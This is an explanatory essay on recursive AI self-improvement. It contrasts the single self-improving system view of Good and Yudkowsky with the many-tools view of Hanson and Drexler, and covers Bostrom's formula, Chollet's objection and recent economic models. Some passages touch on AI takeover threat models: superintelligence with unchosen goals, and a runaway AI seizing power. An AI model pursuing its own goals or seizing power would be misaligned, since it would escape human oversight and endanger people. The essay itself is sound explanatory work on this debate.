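# Recursive improvement in AI: one self-improving system or many tools?

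## What does it mean for AI to improve AI?

Recursive improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones again. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme form of it in 1965. Today the companies that develop large language models, programs such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series that learn from vast amounts of text, use those models to write code, run experiments and check results while developing their successors. People disagree about what this process amounts to and where it leads. Some describe a single machine that redesigns itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human ability. Others see a growing stock of tools, used by many people and organisations, that each make some part of research easier, with no single machine redesigning itself. Which account is right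 affects how fast AI could advance and whether anyone could slow it down.

### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) starts as billions of random numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them until the model does something useful. Before training begins, staff gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and assemble tasks with answers a program can check, for the model to practise on late in training. They choose an architecture, which is the plan by which the weights turn an input into an output. Current frontier models all use some version of the transformer architecture. Staff also choose a learning algorithm, the rule that changes the weights after each batch of examples. Engineers write the training code, which spreads the calculation over thousands of chips and keeps it running when some of them fail. Most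 of the chips come from other firms, especially Nvidia.

Researchers test their ideas on smaller runs before training the final model, and these experiments use most of the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Other staff evaluate the results with exams, coding problems and safety tests, and someone then decides what to try next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026) divides this work into engineering, which covers writing code, running infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which covers choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

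Small gains at many steps add up to a large effect over several years. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he expected data, hardware, algorithms and kernels (the short routines that make a chip carry out one operation quickly) each to get perhaps 20 per cent better, with no single ingredient dominating. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone had, by 2026, cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

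An AI system can help at any of these steps without changing itself. For example, Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The absolute figure means little, as Anthropic concedes, because it depends on how slow the code was to begin with. Claude improves the code, and perhaps whatever model someone trains with it next, but its own weights don't change.

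### Model, tool, agent, scaffold

People use the words "model", "agent", "scaffold" and "tool" loosely, and part of the dispute depends on what they mean. Strictly, a model is the weights together with the calculation that runs on them. It takes in text, produces text, and stops. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, reserves "agent" for a system that pursues a goal in a loop. The system observes the state of things, chooses an action such as running a program or sending a message, and repeats this until it meets some condition for stopping. The scaffold, which the survey also calls the harness, is the surrounding code that turns a model into an agent by supplying instructions, tools, memory and a stopping rule. A tool is a piece of software that does one bounded job when a person or another program calls on it. Many tools contain no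 AI, though some have a language model inside. The same model may therefore serve as a tool when a researcher asks it to write a single function, and later as the core of an agent.

Researchers have used "self-improvement" for several different processes, which makes "self" ambiguous. An agent can edit its own scaffold, which changes how it behaves but not its weights. It can also train a successor with new weights while its own stay the same. Some methods adjust a model's weights while it is in use, for the length of a session. Researchers have also used the term for the much more modest case of a model rereading its draft and correcting a mistake.

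### Two pictures

In the single-system picture, the decisive gains come from one AI system that redesigns itself, or designs its direct successor, and the result is better at designing. Good's argument was of this kind, and it was extended in the 2000s by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. The loop is short because the skill being improved, building AI, is also the skill that produces the improvement. On this view, human researchers, other firms' software and the wider economy matter mainly as the conditions under which the process starts.

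The distributed picture replaces this loop with thousands of longer ones. A better program for cleaning data helps one team train a better coding model. Another company uses that model to write faster kernels, which let a university group run more experiments. The group publishes a new training method, and the first team adopts it. The economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler have each defended versions of this picture. Drexler, in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, a post in his newsletter AI Prospects, calls the mechanism friction reduction: each step of research demands time, money and skill, and a tool that reduces the need for any of these lets people attempt more. He expects research to be comprehensively automated eventually and superintelligence to result, but he denies that a single intelligence will get there by improving itself.

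Drexler rejects the single-system picture and calls it the "legacy view", which implies that it is about to be replaced. But the position is still current. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. "Single-system" and "distributed" are more neutral names for the two positions.

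### Three meanings of one phrase

In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what frontier AI systems can do, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found that people use "recursive self-improvement" in three ways. All three involve some feedback from what models can do to how models get better, but they differ in how much feedback they require.

In the loosest usage, any feedback counts as recursive self-improvement. The note attributes this usage to Karpathy, Patel, Elon Musk and the discussion site LessWrong. Karpathy certainly uses the term this way. He told Patel that compilers, Google Search and code editors were all part of the same speed-up, and that "we've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time". LessWrong is a more doubtful example, because its entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes something much stronger than ordinary feedback. It requires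 a system to improve its ability to make further improvements, with each step yielding more than the last.

A stricter usage requires feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, in which the percentage gained each year rises instead of staying constant, as it does in exponential growth. METR's example is Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he requires a closed loop in which models keep producing models, each generation brings bigger gains than the last, and no efficiency is lost. He sets this standard to argue that current practice will not meet it. He thinks that models do now improve models but that friction reduces the gains at every step, and he expects the trend to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

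In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark use "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and they state that this has not happened. Usage around the company has varied, however. A month earlier, Axios had applied the term to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and Anthropic already saw signs of that. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, which is autonomous, from a "prosaic" version, in which the laboratories' productivity compounds (quoted in Cunningham, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). OpenAI has announced "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems (*RSI Is the New AGI*, 2026), a claim that would be momentous under Anthropic's definition but is trivially true under the loosest one.

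People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether AI is improving itself, answering "for decades", "only with losses" or "not yet".

### Why full automation does not guarantee acceleration

Whitfill and Cunningham decided not to use the phrase in a technical sense. With seven other economists, they ask whether AI progress could become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems alone would keep it speeding up if every outside input stopped growing. Outside inputs include the number of human researchers and the computing power available for training. Because the definition holds these inputs fixed rather than removing them, a laboratory with a constant human staff could pass the test, and one with no human staff could fail it.

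Cunningham and colleagues think that even a fully automated laboratory might fail to speed up, partly because improvements may get harder to find. They disagree with Good, who thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Suppose that each round of improvement lets the automated researchers do 10 per cent more work in a month, but that the next improvement of the same size takes 20 per cent more work. Each round then lasts about nine per cent longer than the one before, so progress slows even though no humans are involved. If the two figures are swapped, each round is about eight per cent shorter. Research is fully automated in both cases, so the outcome in this example depends on whether ability grows faster than difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues express this balance as a formal condition.

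The other obstacle is bottlenecks, which are steps or inputs that limit the pace of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Automated researchers who think of a thousand experiments a day still need chips to run them on, and they may run short of good data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that slow adoption or regulation could keep people doing research even after AI can match them at equal cost. They also reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capability going to infinity in finite time, while many other writers use it to mean only a very rapid rise.

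### Four questions in one dispute

Arguments about whether recursive improvement involves one self-improving system or many tools tend to conflate four questions that have to be answered separately: what is improving, whether it has to be an agent, whether the gains stay in one place, and how strong the feedback is.

AI may improve a model's weights, a scaffold, a piece of training code, a chip or the whole research process. Chen and colleagues sort the papers they survey partly by what is improved, and they single out the evaluator, the test or judge that decides whether a new version is better than the old one. For them, recursive self-improvement in the full, "open-ended" sense begins when a system changes its own standard of "better" as well as itself. In nearly all the work they survey, the system improves against a fixed outside test and people audit the outcome. However, they warn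 that the most advanced work is the most likely to be missing from their survey, because laboratories do not publish everything.

Much of the older literature assumes that the improver is an agent. In a 2007 talk that Cunningham quotes, Stephen Omohundro said that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself. But a program that searches through training settings overnight speeds up research without planning or wanting anything. Drexler goes further and argues that coordinating tools is itself a task, so it doesn't matter how general any one tool is. That may be right in principle, but practice is moving towards agents. Anthropic already describes agents that delegate hours of work to other agents.

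Locality refers to whether gains stay with the project that made them. Every competitor can use a published training method but not a secret one, whether a person or an AI discovered it. In a 2018 essay that Cunningham also quotes, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across the wider economy "or a large firm". The number of systems does not determine locality. A company with ten thousand secret, narrow tools could get far ahead of the rest of the world, while a single self-improving agent would give its owner little lead if every new version leaked.

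The strength of the feedback determines the pace of improvement, but it also doesn't settle whether there is one self-improving system or many tools. Thousands of tools could together produce a self-sustaining acceleration, while a single system that rewrites itself could stall after three rounds. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name PASTA for AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He allowed that it might be "either a single system or a collection of systems".

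Today's large AI laboratories do not fit neatly into either picture. A laboratory might run ten thousand copies of a single model as agents to build the next model. This resembles a single self-improving system because the copies share the same weights, the laboratory can keep the gains to itself, and the product is a direct successor. But no copy redesigns itself. The copies work on separate steps, using tools made by many people and chips from an outside supplier, while people choose the problems and allocate the computing power. Lambert is sceptical of adding more such agents because they are alike and tend to propose the same solutions, so each additional one adds less. But their likeness also means that one improvement to the weights can reach all ten thousand at once, which is not true of any human research staff.

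## Why did Good and Yudkowsky expect one system to improve itself?

I. J. Good's argument takes up only a few sentences, and most later versions of the single-system picture start from it. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most writers date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

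1. People will at some point build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. By definition, this machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. So the machine can design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
5. Those machines can design better ones again, and so on, until an "intelligence explosion" leaves human intelligence far behind.

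Step 4 is fairly safe. If people designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their best work, which is the machine itself. The explosion in step 5 follows only if the gains from one machine to the next don't shrink too quickly, and none of Good's premises guarantees this. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, the successor designs one 5 per cent better, the next gain is 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as step 4 requires, but the total gain never passes about 21 per cent.

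The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The thesis doesn't specify how fast these increases happen. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. The balance grows exponentially, but its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". Good therefore needed two assumptions to get from step 4 to an explosion, one about how large the returns are and another about how quickly they arrive.

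In the paper's abstract, Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, so he had in mind a line of successors rather than a machine editing itself. He did think of the improver as a mind in its own right. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, drew out the consequence in *Technological Singularity*, where he wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits.

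### Seed AI

In 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a system with general problem-solving ability, perhaps slightly above the human level, that starts designing better AI and so sets off a loop of self-improvement. He thought the loop could start with a much less capable system than Good had assumed. A seed AI has to be good at designing AI, but it could be bad at charming people or running a company. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, by trying an enormous number of organisms. A program much cleverer than natural selection, though much less clever than a computer scientist, might therefore make progress if it could try enough designs. His median guess, which he said rested mostly on ignorance, put the starting point between an improved optimising compiler, which rewrites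 programs so that they run faster, and an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in many copies.

Yudkowsky worked out the mechanism in late 2008, while debating Hanson on a blog about whether a generally intelligent AI could "foom", or improve its own abilities very quickly. He gave several reasons why intelligence might grow in jumps. One was the cascade, in which each development makes others possible. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* uses human evolution as an example. Our ancestors got better at modelling other members of the group, which improved their ability to model themselves, and further developments followed until human brains were far beyond those of chimpanzees. Another was the cycle, which the LessWrong user MinibearRex (2012) summarises as a process whose completion causes it to happen more often. A third was insight, a piece of knowledge that makes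 many other problems easier.

The argument for a single self-improving system depends mainly on recursion, in which a process improves whatever is doing the improving. A system that redesigns its own methods of thinking will use the new methods to look for the next redesign. A nuclear chain reaction is a cycle without recursion, because neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons, but the uranium gets no better at splitting.

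### Why a better tool is different

People have always used tools to make better tools. Yudkowsky explained why he thought an AI that rewrites itself would be different in a comment under his 2008 post *Recursion, Magic*, replying to the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. He conceded that computers make some tasks enormously faster, such as working out difficult integrals, but he was concerned with "reinvestable improvement", the part of the gain that goes into better tools for making better tools. He doubted that computer science would have been far behind without the mouse.

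If a programmer spends a tenth of her week typing, an editor that halves her typing time saves her 5 per cent of the week, and even an infinitely fast one could save only 10 per cent. The editor doesn't improve her judgement about what to write next. But a program that finds a better way to search for solutions can use it in everything it does, including the search for its own next improvement.

Yudkowsky made the same point about history. Agriculture, science and computers all produced gains that led to further gains, but nobody could use them to give people larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. Every technology so far has come from brains of about the same size and design. An AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms, so he expected it to progress much faster than humans have.

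The contrast is a matter of degree, however. In the typing example, the gain is small because the editor speeds up only a small share of the work. If a set of tools did 95 per cent of a researcher's work instantly, she could work 20 times as fast with no change to her brain. Yudkowsky could reply that the last 5 per cent would then limit her speed, and that it depends on her brain, the one component nobody can upgrade. That is a good reply if the remaining work does need a human brain. But it is an argument for automating all of the research, and it doesn't show that one system has to do it.

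### Returns on reinvested work

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats Good's missing assumption as an open problem. Yudkowsky asks what return an AI gets on "cognitive reinvestment", which means using its mental work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, so that it can do more mental work. He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, though he warns that he isn't arguing by analogy. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. It dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

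Fermi ran his reactor at a multiplication factor (*k*) of 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because decaying fission products released about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons late. Had *k* been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay before each gain therefore matters as much as its size. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before it can use its ideas will grow slowly even if each idea is excellent, while one that can rewrite its software, or rent more computers the same afternoon, could grow very fast. For this reason, Yudkowsky expected an AI to start by improving its own code.

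He then described three possible worlds. In the "fizzle", each gain in performance takes exponentially more work, so returns grow with the logarithm of effort. With 1,000 units of work and logarithms to base ten, the first return is 3 units. Adding these to the original 1,000 raises the return to 3.0013, and further rounds change almost nothing. In the "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the whole economy gradually, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Robin Hanson. In the "explosion", which he favoured, one system gets large returns quickly and keeps reinvesting them.

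Yudkowsky's simplest illustration of the explosion uses Moore's Law. Suppose that human researchers, thinking at a constant speed, double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that the researchers then start running on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes nine because the researchers think twice as fast, the third takes four and a half, and the total time to infinite speed is 36 months. He didn't believe the numbers, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than raw speed. But he still thought progress would accelerate, because it would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just as AI took over the work.

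Yudkowsky relied mainly on human evolution for evidence that the returns are large. If returns fell steeply, we would expect evolution to have taken ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it did not. Natural selection also could not use the new intelligence to plan its next mutation, so a process that could do so ought to accelerate. This evidence is suggestive at best. He acknowledged that the pressure for intelligence probably rose during the period, which could hide falling returns. Evolution was also improving brains rather than AI software, and the two could get harder to improve at quite different rates.

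The history of science is evidence against this expectation. Yudkowsky admitted that in many fields, exponentially growing investment seems to yield about the same progress each year. He suspected that social factors dilute each researcher's contribution as a field grows, but he also gave the less cynical explanation that earlier discoveries are easier. The difference matters because an AI might escape the inefficiency of human institutions, but it would still face harder problems if later discoveries are harder to make.

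### Bostrom's formula, with numbers

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compressed the question into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to make more intelligent. When it is high, a lot of effort produces only a small gain.

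Suppose a system does all of its own research, so its optimisation power equals its intelligence. If intelligence and recalcitrance both start at 1, the system at first gains one unit of intelligence a year. How fast it improves after that depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system becomes more intelligent.

| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
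|---|---|---|---|
| quadruples | 18 months | 6 years | 24 years |
| stays the same | about 8 months | about 8 months | about 8 months |
| halves | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |

In the top row, a system that has become twice as intelligent puts twice the effort into a problem four times as hard, so it improves half as fast. Improvement never stops, but the fourth doubling would take nearly a century. In the bottom row, the problem becomes half as hard instead, so the system improves four times as fast. Its intelligence would reach infinity after one year, so the assumption must break down before then. The middle row is ordinary exponential growth, which could be very fast but keeps a constant percentage rate.

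Under these assumptions, the system has to get easier to improve as it improves. It is hard to know whether that would happen, and *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives reasons on both sides. Costs in many industries fall as firms gain experience, which looks like falling recalcitrance. But production in those industries doubles faster than costs halve, so the progress may simply reflect growing effort. People optimising a system also often get diminishing returns from further work.

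The formula has its own weakness, because nobody can measure recalcitrance separately from the progress it is supposed to explain. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem in the 2013 report, where a sceptic in an imagined dialogue complains that anyone can count the transistors on a chip but that "difficulty" is a made-up quantity. The other speaker asks whether minds thinking a million times faster than ours would still need 18 months to produce their next generation of hardware. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to extend a historical trend regardless of who is doing the research, but it does not help anyone decide which row of the table is right.

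### What the argument needs, and which parts need one system

For self-improvement to take off as Yudkowsky described, AI must be able to do all of AI research, or at least every part that would otherwise be a bottleneck. It must also be able to copy and edit itself quickly, without waiting for new factories, and the returns from further improvements must not fall too fast. Earlier programs, including EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980 to revise its own rules, failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

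Several programs could do all the research together, with one proposing experiments, another writing the code and a third judging the results, as long as no step were missing. Yudkowsky also allowed for more than one mind. In 2013 he used the word "agency" to include well-coordinated groups, and in 2017 he wrote that it "matters little" whether one imagines a hundred agents or a single one, if from outside they appear to pursue goals coherently. His argument requires unity of purpose, which is a weaker condition than being a single program but a stronger one than being a collection of tools.

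A single system might have an advantage over separate programs in editing, though not in copying, which is easy for any software. An improvement to a single system's design reaches everything it does, but with separate programs, someone has to adapt each improvement to each program. The size of this advantage depends on how compatible AI systems are. In 2013 Yudkowsky leaned towards expecting a single winner, partly because he thought AI designs varied so much that projects could barely trade improvements. However, he gave some weight to Hanson's argument that successful designs would become more alike.

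To the extent that returns fall because the problem is difficult, the rate at which they fall does not depend on the number of systems. Yudkowsky did argue that large groups waste effort. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves on an online forum with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains work together poorly, presumably because speech connects them so slowly. A single game is weak evidence, and it applies more to groups of people than to networks of programs, which can exchange information far faster than people can talk.

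So the three requirements do not imply a single system. Yudkowsky expected one mainly because he thought the returns would be very large. In his deliberately extreme example, a discovery leads to superintelligence within five seconds, and no competitor would happen to make the same discovery in that time. If the returns come more slowly, rivals have time to catch up, and the gains may not stay with one project.

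### Chollet's objection

In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture, and is not a quantity inside a brain that one can turn up at will. His evidence was that children who grow up in the wild don't develop normal human intelligence, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. He thought most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and the other tools of civilisation. Civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI, and he thought that AI could no more build something greater than itself than any single person can. He argued that improvement had been under way for a long time and that progress was roughly linear because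 bottlenecks kept appearing.

The philosophy paper *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes a similar distinction between intelligence, the mental capacity of an individual, and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of technology. If human power grew mostly through techne, a more intelligent individual machine might add less than Good supposed.

Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He agreed that a mind needs an environment but denied that this limits it much. He argued that humans can work on the Moon, although they did not evolve there, because it is similar enough to the Earth that what they have learned still applies.

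Yudkowsky answered Chollet's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem in the same way. The theorem says that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that a general method can still do well in the real world, because the real world is not a random sample of possible problems. His example is a simple rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at about two in three. It starts with no knowledge of the coin, but after a couple of hundred tosses it predicts almost as well as a rule with the right bias built in, and it also works for coins with other biases.

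Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, when discussing the tools of civilisation. Human players had built up knowledge of Go over centuries through recorded games and teaching. AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it in three days by playing against itself. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general system could not do the same with scientific reasoning.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games and know for certain who won each one. Finding out whether a proposed change to a large AI model is an improvement takes days or weeks of computing time. But Chollet's argument has also dated. It relied on the AI systems of 2017 being highly specialised, and a single language model can now write code, prove theorems and discuss the results.

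Chollet and Yudkowsky were closer on bottlenecks than the tone of their exchange suggests. Chollet wrote that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but still ran their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be 50 times as fast. He also guessed that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of five at most. By both guesses, most of the extra speed would be lost to bottlenecks. The disagreement is over whether the remaining speedup is enough to matter, and a factor of 50 plainly would be.

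Yudkowsky also accepted that the world is full of self-improving systems in the loosest sense. He thought we could learn very little from this, because feedback loops, including nuclear bombs, differ so much in speed.

### The restatement of 2025

By the time of his exchange with Chollet, Yudkowsky no longer treated self-improvement as the centre of his case. The MIRI reply describes self-improvement as "only one input" into the broader question of how an AI's abilities grow with more resources and further optimisation. AlphaGo Zero had improved very quickly without being what he would call a seed AI.

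In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that companies grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and that nobody can tell from the trained weights why a system behaves as it does. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like these, it will have goals that nobody chose and everyone will die.

This conclusion requires only that some AI becomes far more capable than people, whether or not it edits itself. A company could build such an AI with human researchers and larger training runs. AI that improves AI could bring the danger much sooner and leave less time to react.

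Their account of how companies make AI also fits badly with the original idea of a seed AI that reads its own source code. Neither a language model nor its makers can read its weights as they would read a program. If the model improves the code that trains the next model, the result is a successor of the kind Good described in 1965.

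## Why did Hanson and Drexler expect progress through many tools?

Robin Hanson's case for many tools starts from the fact that companies that make tools also use them. His November 2008 blog post "Fund UberTool?" opens the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky published in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. Tools can also aid each other in a circle. A more accurate lathe cuts more accurate screws, and an engineer can use those screws to build a more accurate lathe. When the circles are short and the aid is strong, a whole set of tools can improve quickly, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out, and by his count no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

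Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool Corp, which picks tools that aid one another and spends millions of dollars improving them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the main improvements for its own toolmakers, who use them to make the next round of tools. It continues until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

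The plan resembles Yudkowsky's account of a seed AI, except that a firm improves itself instead of a program. Anyone who dismisses UberTool but worries about a self-improving AI therefore has to explain how the two differ. UberTool also depends on secrecy, because if it sold its tools, its competitors would use them too and everyone would advance together.

### Engelbart's head start

Hanson thought that Douglas Engelbart had come closer than anyone else he knew of to carrying out such a plan. In 1962, at the Stanford Research Institute, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help their makers improve those same tools. He called this aim "augmenting human intellect", which he defined as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (quoted in Nielsen, 2015). He had in mind a whole way of working that combined hunches and trial and error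 with better concepts, notation and electronic aids, rather than isolated clever tricks.

He then led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years. In 1968 he showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw the first computer mouse shown in public, along with interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text that the web later relied on. Hanson thought conditions could hardly have been better for an UberTool. Computers were the century's most powerful invention and unusually useful for making better computer tools, and Engelbart understood this in detail long before most people.

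Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. His ideas had a large influence, but the team came nowhere near displacing the rest of the industry. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not even made the team dramatically better at improving the tools. He didn't think Engelbart had missed some key idea, and he doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. The idea of email is simple, for example, but making it work for billions of people has taken spam filters, attachment formats and many fixes that nobody thought of until users complained.

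If most of the value lies in small insights from many people, a leader will find it hard to stay ahead. Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls away from the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when winning once makes it easier to win again, and it narrows when competitors can copy one another or share technical standards. Early in the history of life, one form seems to have wiped out every other. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

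### Yudkowsky's explanation

In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed as an UberTool, but attributed much of the failure to the limits of what software can do for a human brain. Engelbart had written enthusiastically about cutting and pasting text. If he expected this to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter, the true gain would be 2 per cent. Like a faster editor for a programmer, the tool doesn't change the thinking itself. Yudkowsky compared this to running an optimising compiler on its own code. The compiler may become 50 per cent faster, but it doesn't get better at optimising programs, so the gain comes only once.

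He also argued that the outside world is much larger than any one company. A company might make 1 per cent of the progress it depends on and get the rest from chip makers, universities and other firms. If private tools make its staff 50 per cent more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only half a per cent. If it made 60 per cent of that progress itself, the same tools would speed it up by 30 per cent. Repeated gains add little if they shrink quickly. If the 50 per cent boost leads to a further 10 per cent and then a further 1 per cent, the staff end up about two-thirds more productive than when they started. The outside world may have a thousand times as many people.

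Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape both limits, because it could rewrite the part that does the thinking and also take over work that outsiders now do. In another post, "Total Nano Domination", he argued that the more of its own supply chain a project absorbs, the more its gains stay inside it and build on one another. He conceded that no group or country had turned an early lead in computers into lasting dominance. But he asked readers to imagine several countries racing to run copies of human researchers as software, at 10,000 times normal speed. A 50-minute lead would give the leader nearly a year of extra research, which it could use to make its researchers even faster. Yudkowsky didn't expect the future to go like this, and the example assumes that a project could get by without everyone else, which Hanson doubted.

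### A failure that both sides expect

Hanson and Yudkowsky would both have expected Engelbart to fail, so his failure isn't evidence for either one's view of AI. They agree on much of the explanation, since Yudkowsky's company that makes 1 per cent of its own progress is a small team that depends on a large community, which was Hanson's point. They disagree about whether an AI project could ever do without such a community. Hanson saw no reason to treat AI as a special case. He wrote in a comment that many important innovations had given people something new to change deliberately, and that each had made it easier to improve everything else. He asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to "our mental architecture".

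The case is also weak evidence for other reasons. Engelbart's money ran out, so nobody knows how far he could have developed his tools with another ten years of work. He also never tried to keep his gains private, as UberTool planned to do, and instead showed them to a thousand professionals. Hanson gives an impression of the team's productivity but no measurements. Yudkowsky admitted that he was "reading heavily between the lines" of one paper, and the tenfold overestimate is his own supposition.

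The case supports the narrower claim that a team can understand the most important technology of its time years before its rivals and still gain little from it if other people do most of the work on which its progress depends. Anyone who expects one AI project to get far ahead of the rest has to argue that AI inside the project will do that work.

### Drexler's argument from tasks

Yudkowsky's post on nanotechnology drew on Eric Drexler, who had written about molecular machines since the 1980s. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) draws a parallel between Drexler's views on nanotechnology and on AI. Drexler came to advocate manufacturing with atomic precision instead of machines that copy themselves, and he proposes a large set of AI services instead of a machine that improves itself.

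In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS). A service is an AI system that does a bounded task, such as translating a document, with bounded time and resources. One such task is developing new services, so the collection as a whole can eventually do any task people want done. Drexler contrasts CAIS with an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single opaque system that can do everything, pursues goals in the world and modifies itself.

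Hanson's argument was about how innovations spread, whereas Drexler's was about what AI research consists of. Drexler assumed that advances in AI would let people automate every human task, step by step. Whatever people still do in AI research is a human task, so they would be able to automate all of that too. The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the first assumption, which someone who thinks that scientific judgement will resist automation can reject. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", but thought that automating narrower work, such as searching through possible network designs, could speed up research long before that changed.

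The tasks he has in mind include developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. They are only loosely connected, and none of them needs a system that can do everything. A program that designs chips, for example, doesn't have to know how to build benchmarks.

A system able to redesign its own learning algorithm could also improve the learning algorithms of other systems. Its developers would already have worked with weaker versions, so they would know how to use it in ordinary development. Drexler sees no good reason for them to leave the system to improve itself in isolation. He adds that, in the usual story of a runaway AI, the system becomes good at AI research before it becomes good at seizing power, so its developers would have a powerful research tool for some time before they had a dangerous agent.

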